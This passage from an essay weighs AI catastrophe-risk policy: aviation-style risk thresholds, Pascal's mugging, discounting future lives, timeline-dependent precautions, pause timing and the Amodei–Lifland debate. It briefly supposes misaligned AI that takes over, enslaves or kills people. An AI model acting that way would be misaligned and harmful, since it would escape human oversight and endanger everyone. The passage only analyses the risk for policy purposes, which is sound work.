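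Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. By that standard, even a risk of 0.01%, the upper limit of Yann LeCun's estimate, would be a thousand times too high. Price admits that the comparison is rough. Another problem is that airlines measure risk per flight, while it isn't clear whether the limit for AI should apply to each model, each year or the whole of history.

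Price also thinks that setting the danger aside should require stronger proof than investigating it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. The example is more persuasive as a case for paying attention than for drastic action, because hospitals test nearly everyone with chest pain but don't operate on all of them.

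Price's rule also applies to the dangers of precaution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) fears that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That could be a catastrophe, so under the rule nobody should dismiss it just because it seems unlikely.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

If a big enough disaster justifies action at any probability, people could use that rule to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. Even if you think there is only a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is a thousand lives, which are worth more than a wallet. If you still hesitate, he can promise to save more.

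Price accepts that this worry is reasonable but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". A survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) supports him. AI scientists gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, at a time when hardly any headlines were predicting one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such numbers too unreliable for policy, but that is no reason to believe the true figure is one in a billion.

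The objection is stronger against particular precautions, because a large risk doesn't mean that any given plan will reduce it much. In the ten-year example, if early work is only 1% as useful as later work, starting now would bring the finish forward by about five weeks. By the same calculation as before, that would still save about a million lives on average. Nearly any plan looks worthwhile by that standard, including slowing AI down and speeding it up so that it can cure diseases sooner. Comparing precautions with one another makes more sense than comparing each with doing nothing.

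### Do people have to care about future generations?

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less than the same benefits today. At a discount rate r, they divide a benefit t years away by (1 + r)^t. At 3% a year, a benefit thirty years away counts for 41% of its full value and one a hundred years away for 5%.

Discounting makes sense for money, because money invested today can grow. Discounting lives is much more controversial, since a death in 2056 will be no less bad for the person who dies than a death today. But even someone who discounts lives at 3% a year can't ignore the risk of extinction in thirty years, because a 10% chance of losing eight billion people then would count as about 330 million deaths today.

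People who argue for preventing extinction often point to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. That argument isn't needed for a catastrophe within thirty years, because most people alive today would still be alive when it happened. Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe in 2126 would be people not yet born, so a reader has to care about future generations to be moved by it.

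Caring only about people alive today also strengthens the case against delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An 80-year-old waiting for a cure could die during a five-year slowdown, while a child has more to gain from making AI safe first.

### Which precautions depend on the date?

Some precautions are useful whenever dangerous AI arrives, and others are valuable only at the right time.

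| Precaution | If dangerous AI is a few years away | If it is many decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI models from theft | Keeps them from criminals and hostile states | Still stops ordinary theft |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | May spot a dangerous model in time | Still find everyday faults |
| Tools for checking that rivals have slowed down | Make a joint pause possible | Cost little and may never be needed |
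| A ten-year research programme | May finish too late | Has time to succeed |
| A pause in AI development | Could buy time when it matters most | Delays benefits and teaches researchers little |

A politician who doesn't know which forecaster to believe can still support the first three. Banks already accept something like the evaluators, in the form of government supervisors who sometimes work alongside their staff. But these measures can't replace work on takeover itself. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that curbing ordinary human recklessness would be enough, and reply that researchers in separate places could each act sensibly and still create something dangerous together.

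How much a pause helps research depends on its timing, because researchers need a gap between the first models worth studying and the first models that could take over. If companies had stopped for six months in 2023, both would probably have arrived six months later, leaving the gap unchanged. A pause after models worth studying exist makes the gap longer. This reasoning supports Amodei's view of 2023, but it leaves out legislators, who could have used the extra six months to write laws however weak the models were.

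Rules made too early can also restrict the wrong things. Russell opposed a ban on AI research partly because we "don't know in advance which ideas and equations to ban" (quoted in The Next Web).

Forecasts are an unreliable basis for rules even when the technology is well known. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely. A law whose start date was based on one of these forecasts could have been badly timed within months. Legislators can avoid this by tying restrictions to what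 AI can do, if someone can measure that reliably.

### How near dates change the choice

In 2016 people argued about whether to start preparing for something decades away, but by late 2026 some forecasters thought there was too little time left to finish preparing. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. People might be dead or enslaved, or caught up in a war or the release of a bioweapon.

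Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. The table shows the chance that it arrives before the safeguards are ready if people start work on them immediately.

| Time needed for safeguards | No slowdown | Slowdown that halves the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 36% | 19% |
| Ten years | 89% | 65% |

If safeguards take ten years, starting early is no longer enough, and the case for slowing AI becomes much stronger. Even halving the yearly chance would leave people more likely than not to be unprepared, so they would need a longer or more complete pause.

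This is close to the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Both expect AI to improve very quickly, but they disagree about how long safety will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months.

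Suppose a reader thinks such near dates have only a one in ten chance of being right. She puts the risk at 20% a year if they are right and at zero otherwise. Her estimate of the chance that dangerous AI arrives in the first year is then 2%, the same as in the original example. That is enough to justify evaluators and better security, but probably not a long pause on its own. Three years without dangerous AI would cut her confidence in these dates from 10% to about 5%.
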